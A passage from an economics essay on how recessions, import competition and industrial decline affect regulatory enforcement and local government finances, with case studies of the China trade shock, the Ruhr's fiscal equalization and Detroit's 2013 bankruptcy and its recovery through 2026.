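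*The Determinants of Federal and State Enforcement of Workplace Safety Regulations* (Jung and Makowsky, 2013) is a much larger study, covering 1.6 million workplace safety inspections from 1990 to 2010. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects private workplaces directly in about half of US states, while the others run their own programs under federal oversight. Inspectors were 1.6 percentage points less likely to find a violation for each additional percentage point of unemployment. They found violations in about 42 percent of inspections overall, so if the relationship is linear, a five-point rise in unemployment would lower that to about 34 percent.

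Only inspectors employed by US states showed this pattern. Federal inspectors did not measurably respond to unemployment, although both groups follow the same inspection procedure. If workplaces simply became safer in recessions, for instance because they were less busy, federal inspectors should have found fewer violations too. Leniency is a better explanation, and it fits earlier interviews in which OSHA officials "expressed concern about contributing to unemployment when times are bad". However, US states chose whether to run their own programs, so those that did may differ in other ways from those that did not.

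When unemployment rose by one percentage point, US state inspectors who had found a violation were half a percentage point more likely to fine the company, so they did not become more lenient at every step. They may have overlooked borderline cases, so that the violations they recorded were more serious.

In the construction industry, the legal scholar Morantz found that state inspectors cited fewer violations and collected lower fines than federal ones. But Jung and Makowsky cite research that found fewer workplace deaths where US states ran their own programs, so more lenient enforcement does not necessarily mean more dangerous workplaces.

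### Reasonable leniency or lost independence

Deily and Gray's work is compatible with two explanations for why a regulator might go easy on a struggling mill. Closing the mill might do more harm than cleaner air would do good, or the regulator might have become unwilling to challenge a powerful company. In 1989 they modeled a regulator who tries to reduce pollution at the lowest total cost, including the cost to the community. In 1996 they modeled one who tries to maximize political support. Both models predict leniency toward weak plants and large local employers.

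A regulator with limited time may also see little point in forcing a company to spend millions on a plant that will soon close. This could explain leniency toward plants likely to close, but not toward large local employers that were likely to survive.

Some of the evidence fits the view that regulators weighed costs against benefits. They took more action against steel plants with higher emissions, and Quebec's inspectors were more likely to inspect mills whose waste made up more of the river's flow. But Gray and Deily found no sign that regulators considered plants' compliance costs. Large companies faced less enforcement, even after accounting for each plant's local importance, and so did more profitable companies, which could presumably better afford to comply. Political influence explains these results more easily, although companies that specialized in steel, and so had less other income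 to draw on, also faced less enforcement.

Gray and Deily found that inspections fell along with other enforcement actions. This counts against the idea that regulators were weighing costs carefully, because to do that they would need to know how much a plant pollutes. They might postpone penalties, but they should keep inspecting. The evidence is not decisive, since a plant about to close may need less monitoring.

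The regulators' own files would be better evidence. The case for reasonable leniency would be stronger if regulators had weighed the expected harm from pollution against the expected job losses and granted a delay with a fixed end date. The files might also show whether they examined a company's finances before accepting that a plant might close. Regulators would be more likely to have lost their independence if they gave the same delays to healthy plants whose owners merely threatened to leave, or kept renewing delays after business recovered. None of these statistical studies includes such records.

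Leniency toward one struggling plant may also weaken deterrence at others. Shimshack and Ward (2002) found that fines for water pollution reduced violations both at the company that paid and at other companies under the same regulator. Milder actions had much less effect. A regulator deciding a single case can easily overlook the effect on other plants.

The OSHA results suggest that regulators farther from the local economy are less likely to soften enforcement when jobs are scarce, but they can still be lenient. In 2025 the EPA put new air pollution standards for steel mills on hold, according to WFYI's *Steel pollution rule would have better protected NW Indiana residents* (2025). CBS News reports that the mayor of Gary, where officials once feared driving U.S. Steel away, now wants tougher limits on toxic emissions.

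## Import competition and local public services, 1990 to the 2020s

Deily and Gray had only 49 steel plants to study, but the rise of Chinese manufacturing let economists compare hundreds of local economies. US imports from China grew from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, while imports from all other countries nearly tripled. In *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, Feler and Senses (2017) studied how this growth in Chinese imports affected local governments, using a measure of local exposure that David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson introduced in 2013.

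Chinese imports surged mostly because of changes inside China. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson 2021) dates the surge's start to 1992, when Deng Xiaoping extended his economic reforms to foreign trade and investment. Between 1998 and 2007, output per worker in Chinese factories grew by 8 percent a year. US trade policy also contributed, according to *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson 2025). The United States granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

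### How much competition each place faced

Nobody records which shipment of furniture costs which town its jobs, so Autor, Dorn and Hanson had to allocate the imports themselves. They used 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labor market and together cover the mainland United States. For each industry, they divided the national growth in Chinese imports among the zones according to where the industry's workers were. They then added up each zone's portions and divided by its total number of workers:

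ΔIPWᵢ = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ ÷ Lⱼ) × (ΔMⱼ ÷ Lᵢ)

Here Lᵢⱼ is the number of workers in industry j in zone i, Lⱼ is the number in that industry nationwide, ΔMⱼ is the growth in US imports of that industry's products from China, and Lᵢ is the total number of workers in the zone.

Suppose 100,000 Americans make furniture and furniture imports from China grow by $1 billion. A zone with 10,000 of those workers gets a tenth of the increase, or $100 million. If the zone has 50,000 workers in total, its exposure is $2,000 per worker. If it has 500,000, its exposure is only $200 per worker, because laid-off furniture workers make up a much smaller part of the local economy. Providence, Rhode Island, which made toys and costume jewelry, was among the most exposed places in the country. Imports hardly affected Orlando, which depends on tourism.

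Comparing places by import growth alone would understate the harm from Chinese competition, because when Americans buy more furniture, both imports and orders at American factories rise. Autor, Dorn and Hanson therefore used an instrumental variable, meaning an outside factor that moves imports without otherwise affecting the towns under study. They combined the growth of China's sales to other rich countries, such as Germany, Japan and Australia, with each zone's mix of industries in an earlier decade. A Chinese factory that becomes more productive will probably sell more furniture to both the United States and Germany, while a change in American tastes shouldn't affect how much Germans buy from China.

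The method would fail if another shock hit the same industries in every rich country at the same time. Autor, Dorn and Hanson tested for a shared surge in demand, using a trade model that isolates changes in China's costs and productivity. But they could not directly rule out that automation was spreading through the same industries everywhere, as Feler and Senses acknowledge. Autor, Dorn and Hanson could only argue that China's exports grew much faster than those of other low- and middle-income countries, which suggests the main causes were in China. Later researchers checked whether exposure was correlated with trends that began before the imports arrived, and in most tests it was not.

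All of these estimates measure how much worse heavily exposed zones did than lightly exposed ones, so they miss any harm or benefit that every zone shared. They can also be wrong if losses spread between zones. Koller and Stefanova, in *Spatial Spillovers of Local Trade Shocks*, find strong local spillovers, which seem to travel through supply chains and not through workers moving. A zone that makes parts for a furniture factory in a neighboring zone could therefore lose jobs even if its own measured exposure is low.

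### Places recovered jobs, but the original workers mostly did not get them

Import competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but exposed zones still had lower employment rates and lower income per person in 2019. According to the 2021 paper by Autor and colleagues, import competition reduced the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, a little over half of the total fall. About 86 percent of that loss became lower overall employment. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and US-born adults aged 25 to 39. Zones with few college graduates or a narrow range of industries did worst.

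Government benefits replaced very little of the lost income. Most of the increase in benefits was in Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health insurance programs that mainly serve older people. This money goes to residents and their doctors, so it reaches a city's budget only when someone spends it locally and pays tax.

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) then followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019. It measured exposure slightly differently, as the growth in China's share of each industry's US market, averaged across a zone's jobs, and reported effects for a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average. By 2010 such a zone had lost manufacturing jobs equal to 0.8 percent of its original working-age population, relative to other zones. By 2019 the loss had reached 1.4 percent, or about one manufacturing job in seven. Employers outside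 manufacturing had added jobs equal to only 0.5 percent of that population by 2010, but 3.5 percent by 2019. Exposed zones therefore had more job growth over the whole period than the rest of the country.

Former factory workers gained little from this. For the same difference in exposure, people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 were 1.2 percentage points less likely to have a manufacturing job in the same zone in 2019. They were also 1.6 points less likely to be working in a different zone, although economists would expect the collapse of a local industry to push people to work elsewhere. More of them took other kinds of work nearby, often in lower-paying industries.

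Young people starting their careers and immigrants taking their first US jobs filled most of the new positions, many of which were in health care, schools, shops and restaurants. The population grew along with the number of jobs, so the share of working-age adults with a job was still about 1 percentage point lower in 2019 than it would have been without import competition.

Autor and colleagues suggest an explanation they have not tested: aging factory workers stay where they are and retire, Medicare pays for their treatment, and hospitals and clinics hire younger people to provide it. If this is right, two federal programs for older people have been supporting industrial towns, although Congress did not design them for that purpose.

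The recovery is more encouraging for local tax bases than the 2021 findings were. A growing population increases demand for housing, whereas Flint and Gary lost residents for decades. But many of the new jobs pay poorly. The recovery also took more than ten years, and a city that must balance its budget every year cannot use tax revenue from 2015 to pay its teachers in 2005.

Nobody has established whether public services recovered along with employment, which Autor and colleagues list as an open question. Exposed zones gained jobs in schools, but they also gained children, so the extra staff may only have kept up with enrollment.

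### House prices, revenue and spending

To study local budgets, Feler and Senses added up the revenue and spending of the cities, counties, school districts and other local bodies in each commuting zone. They then compared changes over two periods, 1990 to 2000 and 2000 to 2007, scaling up the shorter one to ten years:

ΔYᵢ = γ + β × ΔIPWᵢ + controls + error

Y can be any outcome, such as home values or spending on schools, and β is the effect of import exposure. Looking at changes removes the effect of any permanent difference between places, such as a long tradition of high taxes. The controls include region, the share of workers in manufacturing at the start of each period, and the shares of residents who were immigrants or college graduates.

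Because the estimates add up all the governments in a zone, they may understate what happened to governments like Detroit's. If a factory closes and families move from the old city to a suburb in the same zone, the suburb's gain offsets part of the city's loss in the total.

The effects below come from the working-paper version of Feler and Senses. Each is for an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, roughly the difference in exposure from 2000 to 2007 between zones at the 75th and 25th percentiles. Revenue and spending are per resident.

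| Outcome | Change relative to less exposed zones |
| --- | --- |
| Average household income | −1.5% |
| Median home value | −5.4% |
| Median rent | −2.5% |
| Local tax revenue | −1.7% |
| All revenue raised locally | −2.9% |
| Transfers from other governments | No clear change |
| Total revenue | −1.9% |
| Total spending | About −1% |
| Spending on public welfare | −7.7% |
| Spending on public housing | −6.8% |
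| Spending on public transport | −2.4% |
| Spending on education | −0.9% |
| Spending on public safety | No clear change |
| Property crime | +3.5% |
| Violent crime | No clear change |

In percentage terms, home values fell more than three times as much as income, but tax revenue fell much less than home values. Property tax supplied about four-fifths of local tax revenue but accounted for only about half of the dollar loss. Sales, income and vehicle taxes accounted for the other half, so they must have shrunk much faster. This fits the earlier evidence that property tax responds slowly.

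Total revenue fell by almost twice as much as spending, even though these governments are supposed to balance their budgets. This is partly because total revenue includes items such as utility bills and the earnings of employee pension funds, which do not pay for ordinary services. Feler and Senses treat the estimates for those items with caution. Without those items, locally raised revenue fell by $48 per resident and spending by $44.

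The losses in the table are small compared with local budgets. In 2007 the average zone's local governments took in $3,871 per resident, about 50 percent more than in 1990 after inflation. Spending grew almost everywhere, so exposed zones mostly fell behind the others without cutting their budgets, and nothing in these data resembles Cleveland's default in 1978. But import exposure in the most exposed quarter of zones rose by an average of $4,310 per worker between 2000 and 2007, so their losses were probably several times those in the table.

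The cuts also fell on services that poor residents use most, while the same $1,000 of imports was associated with more people living on low incomes and higher poverty rates, especially among households with children. Property crime rose even though governments kept spending on police and fire protection level. Spending figures alone would not show that a stable budget can provide less safety when more people need protection.

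The estimates also imply about 0.2 more students per teacher in zones exposed to import competition, compared with an average of 14.2 in 2007. Other researchers found that fewer students dropped out of high school in these zones, presumably because factory work had become harder to find. Schools there had relatively less money to teach students, including some who would once have left.

To test whether these places were already in decline before Chinese imports arrived, Feler and Senses checked whether import exposure after 1990 predicted changes in the same zones during the 1980s. It mostly did not. The exception was total spending, which had been growing faster in the zones that imports later hit, so earlier decline can't explain why spending fell behind there. The results also held when they left out individual US states one at a time, including California, which limits property taxes.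 They had no data on student-teacher ratios before 1990, so their result for those ratios is a little less secure.

### What the replication added

Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022), in *A Replication of “Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods”*, repeated the analysis and found that the published results generally held up. They constructed the sample in different ways and removed the statistical weights, which can give a few large places too much influence.

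They also looked at construction, borrowing and cash, which Feler and Senses had not examined separately. Much of the fall in spending was in fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. Governments that faced more import competition also had larger declines in cash and financial investments.

Some cities surely laid off workers such as bus drivers and social workers, but many apparently postponed construction and lived partly on savings, much as indebted cities cut construction and repairs in the 1930s. Postponing construction and drawing on savings only delayed the cost, and a recession began in December 2007, just after the data end. Estimates that stop in 2007 therefore probably miss part of the cost.

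### When the rest of the US state is losing jobs too

Local governments in the US got about 39 percent of their revenue from other governments. States supplied 85 percent of those transfers and the federal government 8 percent, so direct federal aid made up about 3 percent of local revenue. Any substantial aid to a town hurt by Chinese imports would therefore have had to come from its state.

Transfers did not rise on average in exposed zones. States typically distribute money by formulas based on population and poverty, often measured only in census years, so the amounts do not adjust automatically when a town's tax revenue drops. Few people left the exposed zones, so their population figures barely changed. Much of the money is also tied to a purpose such as schools or highways, so a council can't use it to fill gaps elsewhere.

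A state also has to collect the money before it can share it. To test whether this mattered, Feler and Senses separated a zone's own exposure from that of the rest of its state:

ΔYᵢ = γ₁ × ΔIPW in the zone + γ₂ × ΔIPW in the rest of the state + controls

Revenue that local governments raised themselves responded to import competition in their own zone but not in the rest of the state. Transfers fell substantially when import competition hurt the rest of the state. Spending on education, welfare and housing fell when import competition hurt the zone, and fell further when it also hurt the rest of the state. Student-teacher ratios showed the same pattern, but the effect of the rest of the state was not statistically significant once Feler and Senses allowed for correlated outcomes among zones in the same state.

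Local governments raise about $61 of every $100 of their revenue themselves and get about $33 from the state. If a plant closure reduces the revenue that an area's local governments raise themselves by 5 percent, they lose about $3 of every $100. If other regions are also in trouble and the state cuts aid by 5 percent, they lose another $1.65, which increases the total loss by more than half. Michigan's cuts to the revenue it shared with its cities added to local losses in this way.

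Because industries cluster, zones more exposed to import competition tended to be in states that were also more exposed. The correlation between a zone's exposure and that of the rest of its state was 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The places that most needed help therefore tended to be in states less able to give it.

Automation, like import competition, can reduce local public spending. *Industrial automation and local public goods* reports that state and local governments with more exposure to automation had significantly lower revenue and spending per person. The cuts were concentrated in schools, mainly because states reduced their support, and students' test scores declined. Feler and Senses, by contrast, found that the average zone's transfers held steady. One possible reason is that automation hit whole states harder, as car manufacturing is spread across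 much of Michigan, Ohio and Indiana. Automation is a closer precedent for AI than Chinese imports are, because machines displaced the workers.

### Fiscal equalization in the Ruhr

Germany's Ruhr district lost its coal and steel jobs over about six decades. Its mines employed almost half a million people in the late 1950s, and the last one closed in December 2018. No Ruhr city went bankrupt, but this proves little about their finances because German law does not let cities file for bankruptcy. Comparing how cities are funded is more useful.

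Fiscal equalization means transfers from a higher government that offset differences in local revenue. North Rhine-Westphalia, the German state that contains the Ruhr, estimates each municipality's needs, partly from its population and its number of welfare households. It also estimates how much the municipality could raise at standard tax rates. Under its municipal finance law, it pays most places 90 percent of the difference:

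transfer = 0.9 × (estimated need − tax capacity)

If a steelworks closes and a city's tax capacity falls by €10 million, the transfer to the city eventually rises by about €9 million, while a typical American city could expect no increase.

This protection is limited because the money comes from a fixed share of North Rhine-Westphalia's own tax revenue, and officials scale the estimates of need so that the payments use up exactly that amount. The payments therefore protect a city that falls behind other cities, but not if they all decline together. Transfers among German states and from the federal government give North Rhine-Westphalia itself some protection.

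Equalization did not keep the Ruhr's cities out of debt. German cities pay part of the cost of welfare benefits, which rises as jobs disappear, and many in the Ruhr covered their deficits with short-term loans meant for temporary cash shortages. New York had done much the same before 1975. The German cities could keep borrowing, probably because lenders expected the state to stand behind them. In 2011 North Rhine-Westphalia began giving its most indebted cities extra aid if they agreed to balance their budgets. The cities raised local taxes and cut services to do so.

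Critics of German policy argue that so much support delayed adjustment. They have a good case against the coal subsidies, which kept mines open for decades after imported coal became cheaper. Equalization creates a milder version of the problem, since a city that attracts a new employer loses about 90 cents in transfers for each extra euro of tax capacity. But American zones got little help and still took more than a decade to regain their jobs. Feler and Senses think cuts to public services may themselves slow recovery, because skilled workers and growing industries look for places with good ones.

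A city that is losing its industry depends heavily on whether a higher government still has money and is willing to share it. US states had ways to share revenue but less of it to share when factories were closing across the state. The federal government could have afforded to compensate the places that lost, because trade with China probably left the United States as a whole slightly better off, according to the models that Autor and colleagues reviewed in 2021. But it lacked similar ways to share revenue. For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, annual wages fell by $549 per working-age adult and government benefits rose by $17. If AI displaced workers across a whole country at once, there might be no unharmed region to pay for the others, and the national government would have to borrow or find something other than wages to tax.

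## Detroit: from lost revenue to bankruptcy and after, 2000 to 2026

Michigan shared revenue with its struggling cities, but it cut Detroit's share by almost half in the decade after 2002, while the city's own tax revenue was also shrinking. On July 18, 2013, Detroit filed for bankruptcy with about $18 billion of debt and more than 100,000 creditors. Judge Steven Rhodes then had to decide whether the city was eligible for bankruptcy. His ruling, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion Regarding Eligibility* (2013), describes how lost jobs led to lost revenue, failed borrowing and broken services.

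### Fewer workers and less revenue

In 1950 Detroit built half of the world's cars, and at its peak it had about 1.85 million residents. By December 2012 it had 684,799, 63 percent fewer. Jobs in the city fell from 735,104 in 1970 to 346,545 in 2012, and the number of factories fell by about four-fifths between 1972 and 2007. Unemployment among residents rose from 6.3 percent in June 2000 to 23.4 percent in June 2010. By 2012 about 280,000 residents had jobs, a fifth fewer than in 2000.

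| Revenue source | Latest annual amount | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income tax | $233 million | Down $91 million (30%) since 2002 |
| State revenue sharing | About $173 million | Down $161 million (48%) since 2002 |
| Casino taxes | $170–180 million | City expected a fall as casinos opened in Ohio |
| Property tax | $135 million | Down $13 million in one year |
| Utility tax | $39.8 million | Down $15.5 million (28%) since 2003 |

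State aid fell by $70 million more than income tax revenue did. Michigan shares revenue with its cities in two ways, according to Rhodes's *Supplemental Opinion Regarding Plan Confirmation, Approving Settlements, and Approving Exit Financing* (2014) for the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The state constitution reserves part of the sales tax for cities and divides it by population, and the legislature decides the rest each year. Detroit lost money under both because its population was falling and the legislature was cutting aid. A formula based on population works against a shrinking city, unlike the Ruhr's equalization formula.

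Property tax supplies most local tax revenue nationally, but Detroit collected less from it than from its casinos. The city couldn't raise rates to make up the losses because Michigan law barred it from increasing its tax revenue further.

### What the city owed

The $18 billion figure somewhat overstates the burden on Detroit's taxpayers. It included about $5.3 billion of water and sewer bonds, which suburban residents across eight counties helped repay through their water bills. The heavier burden was $11.9 billion of unsecured debt. Retiree health care made up $5.7 billion of that, and the city had saved almost nothing toward it. The city also reported a pension shortfall of $3.5 billion, which the pension funds disputed, and $1.43 billion of borrowing to top up those funds.

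Legacy costs took 38.6 percent of the city's revenue in 2012. Rhodes described this figure as pension and retiree health costs in one passage and as debt service in another, so it probably covers both. The city projected that the share would reach 54.3 percent in 2014 and 64.5 percent by 2017. Even if revenue had stopped falling, the money left for services would have dropped 42 percent in five years, from 61.4 percent of revenue to 35.5 percent.

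Detroit had about 19,400 retirees eligible for health benefits in 2011 and about 9,600 employees by May 2013. The city had once hired enough people to serve nearly two million residents, and it was now paying for their retirement with taxes on fewer than 700,000.

### How the pension borrowing worked

By 2005 Detroit had fallen behind on contributions to its two pension funds. It did not have the money, and borrowing it would have broken Michigan's limit on city debt, so the city got around the limit in several steps.

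- The city created two nonprofit corporations and signed contracts to pay them, officially for the service of helping it fund its pensions.
- The corporations set up trusts, which sold investors shares in the city's future payments. These shares were called certificates of participation.
- The money from investors, about $1.4 billion in 2005 and 2006, went to the pension funds.
- The city could then describe what it owed as payment for future services, which did not count toward the debt limit.

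In 2014 the city itself asked the court to declare these contracts void, arguing that the corporations were shams. Investors and their insurers replied that Detroit had assured them the arrangement was legal. Rhodes thought the city had the better case, but the parties settled before he ruled.

Some of the certificates paid a floating interest rate, so the city risked higher costs if rates rose. To remove that risk, the corporations signed interest-rate swaps with two banks, covering $800 million. If the market rate was below an agreed fixed rate, the city's side paid the banks the difference, and if it was above, the banks paid. With F as the fixed rate and f as the floating rate, the yearly cost was

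interest to investors + payment to banks = f × $800 million + (F − f) × $800 million = F × $800 million

Interest rates collapsed in 2008, and the city estimated that the swaps would cost it about $45 million a year for the next ten years. That cost implies a fixed rate about 5.6 percentage points above the market rate. Rhodes called the swaps a bet that the city had lost "catastrophically". This description is a little unfair to the basic idea, because under the formula, lower interest on the certificates should roughly have offset the payments to the banks. Detroit lost the chance to benefit from lower rates, but its total interest bill was about what it had agreed to in 2006.

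The termination clauses were more dangerous because, under certain conditions, they let the banks cancel the swaps and demand everything they expected to earn from them. By June 2013 that was $296.5 million, more than the city collected in income tax in a year. To avoid an immediate demand in 2009, the city pledged its casino taxes as collateral, agreed to a slightly higher rate, and accepted new grounds for termination, including any downgrade of the certificates. Rating agencies downgraded the certificates in March 2012. A year later Michigan appointed an emergency manager to run the city, which was also a default under the agreement. The banks did not cancel the swaps either time.

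In June 2013 the city missed a payment of about $40 million on the certificates. Syncora, a company that had insured them, told the bank holding the casino taxes to stop releasing the money. The bank withheld about $15 million until the city went to court.

The borrowing gave Detroit time, but it made the city's obligations harder to postpone. Detroit could still put off pension contributions, as it did with about $104 million in 2013, because the pension funds had no claim on its casino taxes. The new creditors were harder to put off because they had contracts, insurers and collateral. Meanwhile, the pension funds kept shrinking, paying out $3.3 billion more over the five years to 2012 than they received in contributions and investment income. By 2013 the city owed money on the certificates and had a pension shortfall again.

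The city also borrowed to cover ordinary deficits, raising $75 million in 2008, $250 million in 2010 and $129.5 million in 2013. By then it had stopped paying many of its suppliers. If it had not put off payments, it would have run out of cash by June 30, 2013, less than three weeks before it filed for bankruptcy.

### Services in 2013

About 40 percent of Detroit's 88,000 streetlights did not work. The police force had shrunk by about 40 percent in ten years. Officers took an average of 30 minutes to reach the most urgent calls in 2012 and 58 minutes in 2013, compared with 11 minutes nationally. They solved 18.6 percent of violent crimes and 8.7 percent of all crimes. The city had closed 210 of its 317 parks in a single year.

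Each fire department mechanic had 39 vehicles to maintain. In February 2013, the fire commissioner ordered crews not to use the hydraulic ladders on their trucks unless someone's life was in immediate danger, because nobody had inspected the ladders for years. Often only 10 to 14 of the city's 36 ambulances were running in early 2013.

Population loss made this work harder. Detroit had about 78,000 abandoned or blighted buildings, and around 60 percent of its 11,000 to 12,000 fires a year started in blighted or empty buildings. Demolishing a house cost about $8,500, so clearing all 78,000 buildings would have cost about $660 million, nearly three years of income tax revenue. These conditions convinced Rhodes that Detroit was service-delivery insolvent.

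### Failing tax and accounting systems

Detroit was also losing the means to collect what people owed it. Staff processed income tax largely by hand, on systems the city had bought in the mid-1990s. Auditors from the federal Internal Revenue Service called those systems "catastrophic" in 2012. Accountants entered 70 percent of the city's bookkeeping records manually, and forecasts of when the city would run out of cash changed from month to month.

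Processing payroll on its old systems cost Detroit $62 per paycheck, about four times the usual $15, which added roughly $14.5 million a year. The work occupied 149 full-time employees, including 51 uniformed officers, at a time when the police took almost an hour to answer urgent calls.

The property assessment system needed upgrading or replacement as well. Outdated assessments keep tax bills high after prices fall, and some owners may then stop paying, so a city may lose little revenue by lowering its assessments. For example, a city that collects 60 percent of its property tax and cuts assessments by 20 percent will break even if its collection rate rises to 75 percent. Detroit's recovery plan relied on lower bills leading more owners to pay. Caroline Sallee, the city's property tax expert, expected a citywide reassessment to reduce revenue at first, then raise it as more owners could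 afford their bills and prices recovered.

It is unclear how much tax Detroit failed to collect. The evidence suggests that old equipment contributed more to the failure than recent layoffs did. The city cut about 2,700 jobs between 2011 and 2013, but its income tax system was already more than 15 years old by then. Postponing the replacement saved money every year but made each remaining employee less productive.

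### Decline, state cuts, banks or mismanagement

Between 2008 and 2012, the city spent an average of $100 million a year more than it took in. Several explanations look large enough to account for this deficit. State aid was $161 million a year lower than in 2002, so restoring it would have closed the gap. Income tax revenue was $91 million lower, nearly as much as the deficit. The interest-rate swaps cost $45 million a year, nearly half the deficit, though most of that money would have gone to investors if rates had stayed high.

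The state blamed the city's management. A state review team found that officials had knowingly overestimated revenue and underestimated spending for years, and the state treasurer reported that departments had overspent the 2010 budget by nearly $58 million. The treasurer argued in 2012 that the city would have avoided its cash crisis if it had followed its budgets. That is true in a narrow sense, but the city would have had to cut services sooner to follow them. The treasurer also worked for the government that had reduced Detroit's aid. A study that the economist Eric Scorsone discussed in Michigan Public's *Is the state to blame for local financial distress?* found that the state contributes to such crises.

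The larger pension fund was mismanaged. City employees could put part of their pay into a savings account there, and for years the fund credited those accounts with its assumed rate of return, even when its investments earned less. The city estimated the excess credits at about $387 million.

The size of the pension shortfall was itself in dispute. The funds' actuary put it at $977 million in 2012, while the city said $3.5 billion. The main difference was how much each expected the funds' investments to earn. A fund that owes a payment n years from now and expects to earn a return r each year needs

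money needed today = payment ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

A pension fund that must pay $100 in 20 years needs $21.45 today if it expects to earn 8 percent a year, but $27.08 if it expects 6.75 percent. Detroit's pension funds assumed about 8 percent. A modest change in the assumption can multiply a fund's shortfall, because the shortfall is the difference between its obligations and its assets. A fund with $90 of assets and $100 of obligations is short by $10. If its obligations rise by 15 percent, it is short by $25.

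The city and its pension funds eventually compromised on an assumed investment return of 6.75 percent and a pension shortfall of $3.13 billion, close to the city's estimate. Judge Rhodes had not decided which estimate was right in 2013 because Detroit was insolvent on either one. Even on the funds' estimate, the city had $5.7 billion of retiree health costs and had set aside almost no money for them.

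Because of these health and pension costs, no single remedy would have been enough for long. The city projected that its yearly cash shortfall would grow from $115.5 million in 2012 to $346 million in 2017. Restoring state aid and income tax to their 2002 levels and canceling the swaps would have added about $297 million a year, enough to cover the 2012 shortfall more than twice over but not the one projected for 2017. The city was seeking bankruptcy and so had a reason to make its forecast look bleak, but the creditors who opposed the bankruptcy produced little evidence against its figures.

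Industrial decline therefore best explains why Detroit could not keep its promises to retirees, because it removed the workers and residents whose taxes were supposed to fund those promises. State cuts brought the crisis forward, and the pension deal exposed the city to creditors who could seize its most reliable income. Better management would have revealed the problem sooner, when the city had more to negotiate with. Rhodes thought the city should probably have filed for bankruptcy years earlier.

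Officials were not candid about the bankruptcy filing. Kevyn Orr, the bankruptcy lawyer whom Michigan had appointed as emergency manager, told residents in June 2013 that pension rights were "sacrosanct" under state law. He also put the odds of avoiding bankruptcy at 50–50, although according to the bankruptcy judge, Steven Rhodes, he knew there was no chance. Rhodes found that the city had not negotiated with creditors in good faith, but he let the case proceed because negotiating with so many of them was impracticable, an exception that the 1976 change in bankruptcy law allowed.

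### Who bore the losses

Rhodes approved the city's plan in November 2014. The table lists the main groups of creditors and what they received.

| Creditors | Claim | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Water and sewer bondholders | About $5.3 billion | No loss imposed |
| Holders of bonds that voters had approved | $388 million | About 74% |
| Holders of other general city bonds | $164 million | About 41% |
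| Banks on the swaps | $288 million | $85 million, or about 30% |
| Investors in the pension certificates and their insurers | About $1.2 billion | About 13% |
| Retirees, for health care | $4.3 billion | About 10% |
| Police and fire pensioners | $1.25 billion shortfall | Full base pension, but less than half of the promised cost-of-living increases |
| Other pensioners | $1.88 billion shortfall | 4.5% cut and no cost-of-living increases |

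Before the bankruptcy, the city had agreed to pay the banks about $230 million. It later negotiated the amount down to $165 million, which Rhodes rejected as too high. The banks ultimately received less than either amount.

Retirees lost far more through health care than through pensions. They recovered 10 percent of the $4.3 billion they were owed for health care, losing about $3.9 billion. That is more than half of the $7 billion in debt that the City of Detroit (2026) counts as canceled. Trusts run for retirees took over the health benefits with much less money, and the city was no longer responsible for those benefits.

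The average general pensioner received about $18,000 a year, so a 4.5 percent cut took about $810. Ending the cost-of-living increases will eventually cost retirees more. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, a fixed pension loses about a third of its purchasing power in 20 years. Some retirees also had to return excess interest from their savings accounts. The plan limited the combined loss to 20 percent of a pension and gave extra help to the poorest retirees.

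Pension cuts could have reached 27 percent without the deal known as the Grand Bargain. Some creditors wanted the city to sell the Detroit Institute of Arts collection. Instead, charitable foundations and the museum's donors promised the pension funds $466 million over 20 years, and the city gave up its claim to the art, which went into a permanent charitable trust. Michigan added a contribution that the parties valued at $350 million over 20 years, but paid it as a lump sum of $194.8 million. The widely quoted total of $816 million adds the two 20-year figures. Discounted at the rate used for Michigan's lump sum, the whole package was worth about $450 million in 2014.

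Michigan's $194.8 million contribution roughly equaled 15 months of Detroit's losses from lower state aid. In return, pensioners gave up any claim that the state constitution's protection of public pensions made Michigan responsible for the shortfall. Rhodes noted that such a claim might have cost the state about $3 billion, though it was unclear whether a court would have upheld it.

Rhodes approved $178 million in fees for lawyers and other professionals in the bankruptcy case, according to the Associated Press' *Major work done, Detroit's bankruptcy judge will retire* (2015).

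### What had recovered by 2026

The court closed the bankruptcy case on May 19, 2026. By then the city had more than $500 million in reserves and had balanced its budget for 11 or 12 years in a row (its own announcements differ). Two rating agencies upgraded the city the week the case closed. Moody's raised it to A3, its first rating in the A category since 1999, according to the City of Detroit's *Two for Two* (2026). In 2013 Moody's had rated it Caa3, well below investment grade.

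The tax base also grew, doubling in five years by Moody's estimate (Bond Case Briefs, *Detroit Wins Investment Grade Rating Decade After Bankruptcy*, 2024). After about six decades of decline, the city gained more than 12,000 residents between 2021 and 2024, though this replaces only about 1 percent of the people it had lost since 1950.

Services are harder to judge. The 2014 plan included about $1.7 billion for restructuring programs over ten years, including $440 million for blight, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Detroit bankruptcy plan approval opens way revival* (2014). Crews have since demolished many of the abandoned houses. A new lighting authority repaired the streetlights with borrowed money, backed by $12.5 million a year in utility taxes. The Associated Press' *Bankruptcy judge gives go-ahead for Detroit lighting plan* put the expected total at $210 million. The city's 2026 announcements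 describe its credit ratings at length but give no police response times to compare with the 2013 figure of 58 minutes.

Much of the financial recovery came from debt relief and outside money. Without restructuring, the city had expected deficits of nearly $400 million a year. Under the plan, it expected to pay creditors about 11 percent of its revenue over the first decade, compared with the 38.6 percent that legacy costs had taken in 2012. The two figures don't cover exactly the same costs, but that can't account for such a large difference.

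The city says bankruptcy freed about $150 million a year for services. According to a Detroit News report cited in Lengel (2026), *Detroit Plans to Pay Off Final Debts in Historic Bankruptcy*, this money came from a ten-year break from pension contributions. If so, the break was worth about $1.5 billion, three times the reserves the city had built up by 2026. During those ten years, others largely paid into the pension funds. The bankruptcy plan expected about $405 million from the Grand Bargain and $464 million from the water department, which got much of its income from suburban customers.

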